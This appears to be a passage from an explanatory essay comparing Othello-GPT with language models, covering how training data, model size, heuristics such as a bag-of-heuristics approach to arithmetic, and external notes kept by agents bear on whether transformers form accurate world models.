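Language models also differ from Othello models in their training data. Van Duijn and colleagues agree with Vafa that the model trained on random games passed the coherence tests because those games covered so many positions. They expect models trained on human writing to form incomplete and partly inconsistent world models, because such writing covers "only the parts people found worth describing". This is plausible, although the number of Othello games may have mattered as much as their variety.

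Othello-GPT is also very large for its task, with about 26,000 parameters for each of the 960 rules in the rule table, so it had little need to find a compact method. A language model has far more to learn for its size, which could lead it to develop more general mechanisms, but also to model common situations well and rare ones hardly at all. Because of this difference, language models may not rely on heuristics to the same extent as Othello-GPT, and they may not represent the world as accurately.

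The nearest comparison in language models is arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic using a bag of heuristics, with many components that each handle a narrow numerical pattern, rather than a general algorithm. Like Othello, arithmetic has a short, exact procedure that the models apparently didn't learn.

But transformers don't always learn this way. Millière and Buckner describe a small one that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method that turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations and reads off the sum. Training then removed the memorised answers, because it penalised large weights. Language models also contain attention heads that continue a repeated sequence whatever the tokens are, so at least some of their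 mechanisms don't depend on particular content. So how a transformer solves one task is only a weak guide to how it solves another.

Othello-GPT also can't write down a board and refer back to it, which is probably one reason it guesses who owns which disc. A language model can write intermediate steps, and one working as an agent can keep a map or notes, or run a program that simulates its surroundings. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the world model then belongs to the whole system, where people can inspect it directly. They add that agents still struggle to keep track of where things are over long tasks.
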